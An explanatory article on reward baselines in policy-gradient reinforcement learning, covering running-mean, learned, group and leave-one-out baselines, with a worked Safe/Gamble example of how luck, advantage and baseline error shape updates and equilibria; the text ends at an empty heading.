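# Baselines in reinforcement learning and whether they make incentives depend on luck

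## What is a baseline, and what counts as luck?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Training makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely and those that lead to low rewards less likely. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and, in recent years, large language models, where the action is a written answer and the reward is often a score from an automatic checker. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and today it is usually a neural network.

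Whether a reward is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Five points is a good result in a game where the usual score is two, but a poor one where it is eight. Most algorithms therefore subtract a reference point, called the baseline, from the reward before they update the policy. But rewards also depend partly on chance, so a sensible decision can get a reward below the baseline through bad luck, and the update then makes that decision less likely. This raises the worry that the policy learns to respond to luck rather than to the quality of its choices.

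To illustrate the worry, suppose a policy repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. "Safe" always gives a reward of 5. "Gamble" gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Gamble is the better decision because its average reward is 6, even though it does worse than Safe 40% of the time.

### The update

The methods at issue are policy gradients, which raise or lower the probability of the action just sampled in proportion to how well it turned out. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave them their basic form under the name REINFORCE. After each action, the weights of the network change by

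Δw = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a the action, π(a | s) the probability of that action under the policy, r the reward, b the baseline and η a small positive step size. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction of weight change that most rapidly increases the probability of action a. The weights move in that direction if r is above b and in the opposite direction if r is below b, and the size of the difference helps determine how far they move.

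For the two-action game, a single weight θ is enough. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of Gamble, so a higher θ means more gambling. The gradient factor is 1 − p after Gamble and −p after Safe. It is larger in magnitude for the rarer action, which makes up for how seldom that action is played.

With b = 0 the rule still works, but inefficiently. Safe always gives a reward of 5, so every play of Safe makes Safe more likely, and Gamble gains on Safe only because Gamble's updates are larger on average. Subtracting a baseline makes some of the learning signals positive and others negative, and lecture slides by Rosenberg (2021) describe even a simple baseline as usually much better in practice than none. The subtraction does not change the average update, as long as b does not depend on the action just taken.

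### Four baselines

The idea of a baseline is older than REINFORCE. An early name for it was "reinforcement comparison", and the usual reference is Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). According to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001), Sutton tested a comparison term in several learning rules and proposed the average reward as a good value for it, based more on intuition and experiment than on proof. Williams then added the term to REINFORCE as the "reinforcement baseline".

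The simplest version is the **running-mean baseline**, a moving average of past rewards:

b ← b + α(r − b)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old rewards lose weight in the baseline b. With α = 0.1 and b = 5, a reward of 10 moves b to 5.5. The algorithm compares the new reward with the old b before updating b, because Williams's result requires a baseline that does not depend on the current action or its reward. If α is 1/t, where t is the number of rewards so far, b is the plain average of all of them.

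A single running mean serves badly when situations differ. If some prompts are easy and others nearly hopeless, even a poor answer to an easy one clears the overall average. A **learned value function** replaces the single number with a prediction v(s) for each situation. In its simplest form, with a separate entry for each situation, the rule is

b = v(s), with v(s) ← v(s) + α(r − v(s))

When v is a neural network, the corresponding step adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error (r − v(s))². This trains v(s) to approximate V(s), the average reward the current policy earns in situation s. In the Safe/Gamble game, that average is 5(1 − p) + 6p = 5 + p, so the right baseline changes with the policy.

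One can also skip the prediction and make several attempts at the same task. With G attempts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the **group-mean baseline** is the same for all of them:

b = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

The **leave-one-out baseline** for attempt i omits that attempt's own reward:

bᵢ = (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Suppose four attempts at the game earn rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 5. The first attempt is 3.75 above the group mean of 6.25, and 5 above the other three attempts' mean of 5. The first margin is 3/4 of the second, and in a group of G attempts this ratio is (G − 1)/G for every attempt. This explains why descriptions of the group mean can look contradictory. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that including an attempt's own reward technically biases the estimate, while *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) treats the two versions as equivalent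 in practice. Both are right, because the bias shortens each step by a fixed factor without changing its direction, and a slightly larger step size cancels the difference.

Language-model training in 2026 relies heavily on group baselines. The prompt is the situation, and these methods in effect treat the whole response as a single action, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025) explain in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes it as the main method in current training on automatically checkable problems, with 8 or 16 attempts per prompt as the conventional group size. GRPO subtracts the group mean and, in its standard form, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is a separate step from the baseline. The variant Dr. GRPO drops that division.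 REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses a leave-one-out baseline.

Groups are appealing mostly because they save computing resources. They don't need a second network for the value function, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, but the trainer has to choose how many attempts to make at each prompt. The main alternative is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a value function alongside the policy. PPO is still used, for example as one of the comparison methods, along with RLOO and GRPO, in *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), which studies language-model agents that act over many steps. Research on learned value functions also continues. *Le Critique* studies value functions with access to extra information, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates the value from the model's own internal states.

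### Luck

Williams lists three places where chance enters: which situation the environment presents, which action the policy samples, and which reward the environment returns for that action in that situation. Luck, in the sense that matters here, is chance in the reward once the situation and action are fixed. Let Q(s, a) be the average reward of action a in situation s. Then

luck = r − Q(s, a)

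In the game, Q is 6 for Gamble and 5 for Safe. Luck is +4 when Gamble wins, −6 when it loses, and always 0 for Safe. Gamble's luck averages to zero when weighted by probability. The same is true of any action, because luck is the deviation from that action's own average.

This allows an exact split of the signal that drives the update:

r − b = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [r − Q(s, a)] + [V(s) − b]

The first bracket is the advantage, which is how much better the action does on average than the policy's average result in that situation. The second is luck, and the third is the error in the baseline. A perfect baseline, with b equal to V(s), removes only the baseline error. If the policy picks Safe and Gamble equally often, V is 5.5 and the advantage of Gamble is 0.5. Luck of +4 or −6 is eight or twelve times as large as the advantage the update has to detect.

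Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate the same distinction with a lottery. Two people each pick their favourite numbers, and one wins the grand prize. The winner's pick did lead to the prize, but both picks had the same expected value, so the difference between the two players is luck. An example from Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, shows how luck affects learning. Alice plays football badly, but a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent and wins the game. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the update makes all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. An ordinary baseline does not help, because the best prediction before the game was an even chance of winning.

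In a task with many steps, the gap between the final reward and Q(s, a) depends on the policy's own later random choices as well as the environment's randomness. Pan and Schölkopf separate the two by treating the environment as an imaginary second player. The total reward is then the average reward, plus the advantages of the policy's actions, plus the effects of the environment's "moves", and only those last effects count as luck. For a single decision such as Safe or Gamble, luck defined this way equals r − Q(s, a).

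It also follows that if a language model's whole response counts as the action, and a checker always gives the same response the same mark, then r equals Q and there is no luck. A response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is then an action with a high average reward, even though we would call it lucky in everyday speech. Luck appears when the same response could have received a different mark, because the grader is noisy or because the question is about something random.

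Luck can also be shared or private. Suppose two people sell ice cream on the same beach. Rain on Saturday reduces both sellers' takings, so it is **shared luck** when we compare the two that day. If one seller's freezer breaks down, that is **private luck**, and it distorts the comparison. Whether luck is shared or private depends on the comparison as well as the event. If we compare a seller's Saturday takings with their own average over the past month, the rain is private luck because it did not fall on the other days. A running mean and a group mean can therefore treat the same bad luck differently. In the Safe/Gamble game, each play of Gamble gets its own draw, so its luck is private.

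If luck adds the same amount to every reward in a group, subtracting the group mean removes it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses this kind of cancellation. Its method outperformed all its rivals on a test task with heavy noise, which the paper attributes to shared noise cancelling out when one outcome is subtracted from another. Without noise, several rivals did as well or better.

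But a shared draw can affect rewards by different amounts. Bereket and Leskovec train models to forecast the results of biological experiments, and they score each group of forecasts against a single observed result. Suppose an effect occurs 60% of the time, one response forecasts 60% and another 90%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The overconfident 90% forecast scores better if the effect occurs (−0.11 against −0.51) and much worse if it doesn't (−2.30 against −0.92). The 60% forecast scores better on average, but which one scores better in a single case depends on the draw.

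### Two senses of "incentive"

Training can give a policy an incentive to gamble in two senses, neither of which requires the policy to want anything. In the first, a single update after one outcome makes gambling more likely. In the second, training settles on a policy that gambles. Training settles at an equilibrium, which is a policy whose expected update is zero, with the expectation taken over all the actions the policy might sample and all the rewards that might follow.

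With a baseline, the incentive from a single update depends on luck. Luck is one of the terms in r − b, often the largest, so the same action in the same situation can become more likely after one outcome and less likely after another. The point where training settles does not depend on luck by default, because luck averages to zero for each action and the plain update is proportional to r − b. This default holds only under certain conditions, and some common changes to the update break them.

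The Safe/Gamble game raises two separate questions: how the probability of choosing Gamble changes just after it gives a reward of 0, and whether a policy trained on thousands of such plays still ends up choosing Gamble.

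## Does subtracting a baseline change what the policy is trained to do?

On average, subtracting a baseline does not change what the policy is trained to do, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action just taken. A different baseline changes each update, sometimes including its sign, but these changes cancel when we average over the actions the policy might have sampled.

### Why the baseline cancels

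Take one situation s and a fixed baseline b, and leave out the step size. The average update weights each action's update by that action's probability:

Σₐ π(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Q(s, a) can replace the reward here because luck averages to zero for each action. The part that contains b is

−b × Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Subtracting a baseline b adds −b × Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) to the expected gradient. Since ∇log π(a | s) equals ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s), the probabilities cancel and leave −b × Σₐ ∇π(a | s). This sum is the gradient of Σₐ π(a | s), which equals 1 whatever the weights are. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

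In the Safe/Gamble game, the two gradient factors, weighted by their probabilities, add up to p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. The baseline b therefore drops out of the average update, which is p(1 − p) × (6 − 5). At p = 0.5 this is +0.25, whether b is 0, 5.5 or 1,000. The average update is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so it always favours Gamble, the better decision.

Subtracting a baseline generally leaves the average update following the gradient of the policy's average reward, as Williams proved for REINFORCE. His theorem also allows each weight its own baseline and step size. With unequal step sizes, the average update no longer follows the gradient exactly, but it never points against it. He extends the result to tasks in which a single reward arrives after many steps. The same reasoning applies to a language model's whole response, because the log-probability of a response is the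 sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with very high-resolution images, presents the argument in this form.

Weaver and Tao showed that using a baseline other than the average reward adds no bias. They describe an earlier analysis by Marbach and Tsitsiklis, according to which such a baseline adds a bias proportional to its distance from the average reward, and show that the factor multiplying this distance is zero.

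### Baselines made from noisy rewards

The proof treats b as a fixed number, whereas a running mean is full of past luck. Suppose b starts at 5.5 in the Safe/Gamble game, α is 0.1, and Gamble wins three times in a row. The running mean climbs to about 6.72. If the policy is at p = 0.5 when it next acts, the two actions contribute

Gamble: 0.5 × 0.5 × (6 − 6.72) = −0.18

Safe: 0.5 × (−0.5) × (5 − 6.72) = +0.43

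The sum is +0.25, as before. The lucky streak raised the baseline, so both actions compare less favorably with it. But the streak happened before the policy sampled its next action, so the baseline is the same whichever action it samples. The proof holds for each possible history, so it also holds for the average over histories. Past luck can still affect the policy through the earlier updates.

Including the current reward in the running mean violates Williams's condition, but it is harmless in the simplest case. If the algorithm updates b before comparing it with the reward, the margin becomes (1 − α)(r − b), where b is the value before the update. When α is 0.1, every step is therefore 10% shorter and nothing else changes.

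The factor (G − 1)/G for the group mean has the same cause. With bᵢ as the leave-one-out baseline, the rewards of the whole group add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the margin over the group mean is

rᵢ − [rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ] / G = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

An attempt's own reward has weight 1/G in the mean, so subtracting the mean removes 1/G of the signal. Bay and Yearick state this identity as a proposition.

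*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) holds the other attempts fixed to show that the leave-one-out baseline does not change the expected update. Their average is then a constant, so the baseline term vanishes as above, and it stays zero after averaging over the other attempts. So with a group mean, the expected update is exactly (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the average reward. The factor is 1/2 for two attempts, 7/8 for eight and 15/16 for sixteen. A positive factor cannot move an equilibrium, because the gradient is zero there. It could matter if a trainer used groups of very different sizes, since prompts with two attempts would then count for about half as much as prompts with sixteen.

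An algorithm with a neutral baseline can still optimize something other than the average reward. *Advantage Shaping* also covers a method that multiplies each attempt's margin by an estimate of the probability that several other attempts all fail. The estimate uses only the other attempts, so the baseline still cancels, but the weighting deliberately changes the goal to Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. For K = 2, a prompt with a 90% success rate gets a weight of 0.1, and a prompt with a 10% success rate gets 0.9.

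### Two tasks, one baseline

A baseline can be badly wrong for a task and still leave the average update unchanged. Suppose a policy trains on two equally frequent tasks, with a separate weight for each. In the hard task, the better action gets a reward of 3 and the worse one gets 1. In the easy task, the rewards are 9 and 7. The policy picks each action with probability 0.5, and the baseline is the global mean reward, 5. Each action in a task always gets the same reward, so luck plays no part in the rewards.

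Every outcome in the hard task falls below the baseline, so every update pushes down the action just taken, including the better one. The weight to look at is the better action's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, like θ in the Safe/Gamble game. Its gradient factor is +0.5 when the policy takes the better action and −0.5 when it takes the worse one. The expected update with the global baseline is

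0.5 × (3 − 5) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = −0.5 + 1 = +0.5

With the hard task's own mean of 2, it is

0.5 × (3 − 2) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) × (−0.5) = 0.25 + 0.25 = +0.5

The global baseline pushes down both actions, but it pushes down the worse one twice as hard. With only two actions, lowering the probability of one raises the other's, so the net effect favours the better action. In the easy task, both actions are pushed up, the better one harder, and the expected update is again +0.5.

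The individual updates are very different, though. With the task's own mean as the baseline, the update is +0.5 after either action, so one attempt gives the average exactly. With the global baseline, the update is −1 after the better action and +2 after the worse one. These updates have the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging n independent updates divides the standard deviation by √n, so reducing it to 0.1 would take 225 attempts.

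Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, make a similar calculation for conversations that last many turns. In their approximation, a group-level baseline gives every dialogue the same reference value at a given turn, even if one is close to agreement and another is breaking down. Each mismatch adds variance in proportion to its square, so the total grows as conversations get longer. They therefore use PPO with a learned value function instead of GRPO. Their PPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal in 52.3% of cases on a social-dialogue benchmark, against 48.6% for an earlier GRPO-based method on the same model. But the two methods also use different rewards, and the earlier one trains on single turns, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the baseline.

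### What the baseline is for

A baseline is meant to reduce variance, which is how widely single updates scatter around their average. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a control variate, a general statistical tool. To estimate an average from noisy samples, one subtracts another quantity that fluctuates with them and whose average is known. Here that quantity is the baseline's contribution to the update, which averages zero.

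Lower variance can affect which action the policy ends up choosing, as well as how fast it learns. Williams considers a policy with two actions whose rewards are always positive. With b = 0, the policy follows a kind of biased random walk and can end up at the worse action. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update favours the better action. In the example above, a baseline of 2 lies between the hard task's two rewards, but a baseline of 5 doesn't.

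For tasks that go on indefinitely, with a reward at each step, Weaver and Tao proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the run gets longer and the discount factor approaches 1. A constant baseline is a single number used in all situations, and the best one minimises the variance of the gradient estimate. The discount factor sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. An action gets credit only for the next reward when the factor is 0, and nearly full credit even for much later rewards when it is close to 1. The theorem also needs regularity conditions, including that the system settles into a single long-run pattern of visits to its states.

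The limit makes intuitive sense because, with a discount factor near 1, each action gets credit for many later rewards, most of which it hardly influenced. These rewards average out to the long-run mean, so subtracting that mean keeps them from outweighing the rewards the action did influence.

Weaver and Tao checked this on a three-state system where they could calculate the true gradient. They tried constant baselines between zero and 1.4 times the average reward, with 300 gradient estimates for each combination of constant and discount factor. The best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99. They also trained 200 controllers to swing up a two-part arm, 100 with a running-average baseline and 100 without one. Apart from a few bad runs, the controllers with the baseline matched the best one the researchers had designed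 by hand, while those without it did so far less reliably.

The theorem doesn't apply to a single decision, where the average reward is generally not the best baseline. Weaver and Tao cite this exception, which Dayan found in 1990. With two actions, the best baseline weights each action's average reward by the probability of the other action. Greensmith and colleagues derive the general rule, which weights each action's average reward in proportion to the action's probability times the squared length of its gradient factor. Rare actions have large gradient factors, so their rewards count for more than they would in an ordinary average.

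Suppose the policy in the hard task has learned to take the better action 90% of the time. The task's mean reward is then 2.8, while Dayan's formula gives a baseline of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

| Baseline | Update after the better action (90%) | Update after the worse action (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (as before) | −0.20 | +3.60 | +0.18 | 1.14 |
| 2.8 (the task's own mean) | +0.02 | +1.62 | +0.18 | 0.48 |
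| 1.2 (least variance) | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0 |

With a baseline of 5, nine updates out of ten go in the wrong direction, but the rest are large enough to outweigh them. The bottom row reaches zero only because the rewards in this example involve no luck. Greensmith and colleagues prove that using a constant baseline b instead of the best constant b* adds variance equal to (b − b*)² times the average squared length of the gradient factor. The standard deviations agree with this formula. For b = 5, it gives 3.8² × 0.09, or about 1.30, whose square root is 1.14.

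It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to Greensmith and colleagues, the average is a good choice when the size of the gradient factor is only weakly related to how good the outcome is. Williams read Dayan's simulations as showing only a slight gain in speed over the average reward. People still use the average partly because it is easy to estimate. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) describes the value function as a clearly useful baseline, but a heuristic with little formal justification.

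### Conditions of the proof

Four conditions are enough to prove that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and that this update follows the gradient of the average reward.

**The baseline does not depend on the current action.** Suppose instead that the algorithm subtracts Q(s, a), which is 6 after Gamble and 5 after Safe. This removes the advantage along with the baseline error, even though Q(s, a) looks like the most accurate baseline possible. Only luck remains in the signal, so the average update is zero at every p and the policy wanders at random.

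A baseline can still depend on the current *luck*. For an ice-cream seller, the neighbour's takings on the same rainy day are a valid baseline because they don't reveal what the seller chose to do. *Le Critique* describes independence from the current action as sufficient but not necessary, because only the baseline's average contribution has to be zero.

For leave-one-out baselines, the condition also requires the policy to draw its attempts independently. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) studies samplers that spread the attempts out to cover more of the possible answers. The other attempts then carry information about the current one, so the baseline biases the update. In the hard task at even odds, a sampler that always drew one attempt of each kind would double the average update from 0.5 to 1. At odds of 90 to 10, a sampler that made the two attempts differ as often as possible would increase it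 by only 11%, so no single step size works for both. *QuasiMoTTo* corrects the bias by rewriting the update as an average over pairs of attempts and reweighting each pair to undo the sampler's effect.

**The data come from the current policy.** If an older policy produced the attempts, the sum weights the gradient factors by the wrong probabilities, and b no longer cancels unless the algorithm corrects for the difference.

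**The update uses the advantage linearly.** If the algorithm instead divides r − b by the spread of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does, the errors on either side may not cancel. Bay and Yearick identify this division as the step that changes the objective.

**An attempt's reward does not depend on the other attempts.** If the trainer instead rewards an attempt for doing better than the rest of its group, the value of an action depends on what else the policy tends to produce, and the update may no longer follow the gradient of the original average reward.

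## Is a good decision punished when luck is bad?

Yes, a good decision is punished in an episode where luck is bad. When Gamble loses, the update makes gambling less likely, even though Gamble is the better decision. But Gamble wins more often than it loses, and its wins raise its probability by more in total than its losses lower it, so the average update still makes gambling more likely.

### One lost gamble

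The learning signal r − b is the sum of the advantage (the decision term), luck and the baseline error. Suppose the policy picks Safe and Gamble equally often and the baseline is exact, at 5.5, so its error is zero.

A lost Gamble has a decision term of +0.5 and a luck term of −6, so its signal is −5.5. Safe has a decision term of −0.5 and no luck, so its signal is −0.5. In that episode, the better decision gets a penalty eleven times as large as the worse one. A won Gamble scores +4.5, and Gamble's average signal is

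0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × (−5.5) = +0.5

which is exactly its decision term.

With a step size of 0.1, a loss changes the weight θ by 0.1 × (−5.5) × 0.5 = −0.275, which lowers the probability of gambling from 50% to about 43%. A win would have raised it to about 56%. Playing Safe would have raised it to 50.6%, because the penalty on Safe makes gambling more likely.

A lost Gamble scores 5 points less than Safe whatever the baseline is, so dropping the baseline would not remove this disadvantage. Without a baseline, a lost Gamble has a signal of zero, while Safe has a signal of +5 every time. The baseline only determines whether the difference appears as a penalty for losing or as a reward for playing safe.

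The exact baseline, 5 + p, also moves as the policy learns:

| Probability of Gamble | V | Signal if Gamble wins | Signal if Gamble loses | Gamble's average signal | Safe's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | +4.9 | −5.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 | +4.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 5.9 | +4.1 | −5.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 6 | +4 | −6 | 0 | −1 (never played) |

When the policy always gambles, the baseline is Gamble's own average, so wins score +4, losses score −6, and the scores average to zero. Gamble is still the better decision, but its average score no longer reflects that.

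As the policy improves, the penalty for losing grows slightly but has much less effect, because the gradient factor after Gamble is 1 − p, which shrinks as the policy gambles more often. At p = 0.99, a loss scores −5.99 and lowers the probability of gambling only from 99% to 98.994%. One play of Safe scores −0.99 and raises it to about 99.09%. Safe moves the weight sixteen times as far as the loss does, although its score is only a sixth as large.

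### What gets the same penalty

A single signal penalises bad luck and bad decisions alike, because it depends only on the reward and the baseline. Suppose there is a third action, Dud, which always gives 0, and the policy picks it so rarely that V stays at 5.5. Dud and a lost Gamble both score −5.5, so no algorithm could tell them apart from that number alone. Dud's score comes entirely from the decision term, while the lost Gamble's is the sum of a decision term of +0.5 and bad luck of −6.

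The difference between the two actions shows up over repeated plays. If we hold the policy fixed, the signals from a hundred plays of Dud add up to −550, while those from a hundred plays of Gamble add up to +50 on average. So two outcomes with the same reward in the same situation get the same signal, but two actions get the same average signal only if their average rewards are equal.

Good luck can also make a bad decision score well. If Gamble won only 40% of the time, its average reward would be 4, and Safe would be the better choice. If the policy chose each action equally often, V would be 4.5, so Gamble would score +5.5 when it won, while Safe would score only +0.5. Averaged over wins and losses, Gamble's signal would still be −0.5.

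The same accounting works in tasks with many steps. In Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, the terms for the policy's actions average to zero over the actions it might take, and the terms for the environment's moves average to zero over what might happen next. They point out that a known result about comparing policies follows. If we average the total reward while a second policy acts, but measure advantages under the first, the luck terms still average to zero, so the difference between the two policies' average total rewards is the average sum of the advantages. In the Safe/Gamble game, always gambling earns 0.5 more on average than the even mix, which is Gamble's advantage under the even mix.

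### Where the policy settles

A softmax policy gives each action a a logit θₐ and converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ)

The sum runs over all actions. When the policy samples action a, the gradient factor for θₐ is 1 − π(a). When it samples any other action, the factor is −π(a). With an exact baseline, the average over all the actions it might sample is

π(a) × (Q(a) − V) − π(a) × Σ π(a′) × (Q(a′) − V)

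The sum in the second term is zero, because V is the policy's own average. What remains is

average update of θₐ = η × π(a) × (Q(a) − V)

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts its convergence proofs from this formula. In tasks with many steps, the formula has one more factor, which is how often the policy visits the situation.

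At an equilibrium, this update is zero for every action, so in any situation the policy visits, each action has either zero probability or zero advantage. The actions still in use therefore all have the same average reward. If the baseline is also exact, the decision term and the baseline error are both zero for these actions, and any praise or blame they still receive is due to luck.

If Gamble won exactly half the time, both actions would average 5, and any mix of them would be an equilibrium. Wins would score +5, losses −5 and Safe 0. Each win or loss would still change the policy, but these changes would cancel on average. How far they could move the policy in a finite run is a separate question.

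When one action is strictly better, a softmax policy can only approach the equilibrium, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that, except in degenerate cases, the objective has no stationary point, and the policy approaches the optimum only as some weights go to infinity.

The policy moves slowly toward always choosing Gamble. If every update in the Safe/Gamble game equalled its average, a policy that started at even odds with a step size of 0.1 would need about 130 plays to gamble 90% of the time, about 1,100 to reach 99% and about 10,000 to reach 99.9%. Mei and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With exact gradients, the shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and it can't shrink faster. So the average update does lead a policy to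 choose Gamble almost every time after thousands of plays.

The equilibrium result does not cover actions the policy has stopped taking. "Always Safe" is also an equilibrium, because Safe is the only action taken and its advantage is zero, even though Gamble would have an advantage of +1 if the policy tried it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that gradient ascent still eventually reaches the best policy if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and training starts from every situation with some probability. But the paper also notes that any nearly deterministic policy, good or bad, has a gradient close to zero.

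Mei and colleagues give an example of how long "eventually" can be. Three actions have fixed rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to the best one after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. At the start of the slow run, the second-best action's logit rises about 4.4 times as fast as the best one's, mainly because its probability is five times as high. Once the second-best action dominates, V is close to 0.9, so the best action's advantage is only about 0.1, and its low probability shrinks the update further.

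This example involves no luck, since the rewards are fixed and the updates are exact. If the rewards were noisy, nearly all of the praise and blame during those thousands of updates would come from luck, even though the policy would still not be the best one. Signals that are almost entirely luck are therefore weak evidence that training has found the best policy.

Trainers also often change the objective in a way that moves the equilibrium. For example, an entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random. It adds −τ log π(a) to the reward of action a, where τ sets the bonus's strength, so rarer actions get a larger bonus. At equilibrium, actions have equal average rewards when the bonus is included, so the advantages computed without it are not zero.

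With τ = 1, the Safe/Gamble policy settles at about 73% Gamble. Gamble earns 6 plus a bonus of 0.31, and Safe earns 5 plus a bonus of 1.31. Without the bonus, Gamble's advantage is +0.27 and Safe's is −0.73, so the decision terms remain nonzero in the settled policy. With τ = 0.1, the policy gambles 99.995% of the time, so the difference hardly matters.

### Luck and pessimism

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split a closely related quantity in a different way. They study the prediction error

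r + γV̂(new) − V̂(old)

where V̂ is the agent's estimate of future reward before and after the latest step, and γ is the discount factor. They propose this error as a definition of happiness for such agents, and set aside whether the agents experience anything. For a single decision nothing comes afterwards, so the error is just r − b, with the old estimate as the baseline.

Part of the error is the "payout", the gap between the reward and the reward the agent expected. The rest is "good news", the change in what the agent expects from the future. Each part can come from *luck*, the gap between what happened and its true average, or from *pessimism*, the gap between that true average and the agent's estimate of it.

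In one example, Mary is on a plane when a flight attendant gives her a free drink and the engines then fail. If she had assumed the flight was safe, the engine failure is terrible news that outweighs the drink. If she had expected a crash all along, the failure changes little, and the drink leaves her with a positive prediction error overall. The two cases differ only in her reference point.

Pessimism in this sense is the baseline error V − b. But Daswani and Leike define luck more broadly than the luck term above, because they take the average *before* the agent picks its action. Their luck is the sum of the decision term and the luck term above. If a policy that chooses Safe half the time plays Safe, they would count the result as bad luck of −0.5, although nothing random happened after the choice.

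An agent that knows its environment has an expected error of zero. Its estimate equals the true average, so pessimism is zero. The other two parts of the error are the reward minus its average and the new estimate minus its average, and each of these averages to zero by definition.

The proof holds for every policy, including poor ones. The expected error is zero for an informed agent that always plays Safe and for one that always gambles. An average error of zero is therefore a sign that the baseline is accurate, whether or not the policy is good.

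The result changes if the agent estimates the value of one policy while following another. Daswani and Leike prove that if an agent has learned the value of the best policy but follows a different one, its expected error is zero or less. In the Safe/Gamble game, the best policy's value is 6. An agent that uses 6 as its baseline but plays at even odds earns 5.5 on average, so its average error is −0.5.

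Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can end up in this position. It learns the value of the best policy but usually explores at random some of the time. SARSA, a related algorithm, learns the value of the policy it follows, including its exploration. Daswani and Leike conclude that SARSA has the higher error on average.

A baseline of 6 makes the scores negative on average, but this does not bias a policy gradient, because subtracting any fixed number leaves the average update unchanged. The baseline does change which plays contribute to that update. Gamble now scores +4 or −6, which average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, so plays of Gamble contribute nothing on average. Safe scores −1, and this penalty provides the whole push towards gambling.

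### Does a lucky environment leave a trace?

An informed agent's errors average to zero whether its environment is generous or harsh. Daswani and Leike compare this with the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people return to their usual level of happiness after major good or bad events. But a lucky or unlucky environment can still make a difference after the agent has learned it, unless luck means that all rewards are higher or lower by the same amount.

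Suppose every reward in the Safe/Gamble game rises by 100. Once the baseline has also risen by 100, every signal is the same as before and training leads to the same policy. The only lasting effect is on the baseline, which at even odds is 105.5 instead of 5.5.

A change in rewards also affects the learning signals temporarily, while the baseline catches up. If all rewards rise by 3, a running-mean baseline with α = 0.1 at first makes the signals 3 points too high on average. The excess falls to about 1 point after ten rewards and totals 30 points over the whole adjustment. The policy gets extra credit for whatever it does in this period, but as with any baseline error of this kind, the effect on its updates cancels on average.

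Luck that favours particular actions does have a lasting effect on the policy. If Gamble's chance of winning falls to 40%, its average reward falls to 4 and the average update moves the policy toward Safe. A baseline should not hide this, because gambling is a bad decision rather than an unlucky one when Gamble usually loses and its wins are no larger than before.

The amount of luck also affects the signal, even when the average rewards are the same. For example, Gamble and an action that always gives 6 have the same average reward. If a policy always takes one of these actions, its baseline is 6 and its average signal is zero. But the fixed action's signal is zero every time, while Gamble's is +4 or −6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Any policy that is not completely deterministic will keep changing in response to Gamble's signals.

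Finally, how much reward an environment offers matters when the policy can choose whether to enter it. If the policy first chooses between the earlier hard task (rewards of 3 and 1) and easy task (9 and 7), also at even odds, its value at the start is 5. With no discounting, choosing the easy task produces a prediction error of 8 − 5 = +3, and choosing the hard one produces 2 − 5 = −3.

This is the good-news part of the error, and it makes the policy more likely to choose the easy task. Within the easy task, the baseline is 8, and the two actions score +1 and −1. The algorithm credits the easy task's higher rewards to the decision to choose it and gives the later actions no extra credit. If chance assigned the task instead, the +3 or −3 would be luck.

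### When people compare across contexts

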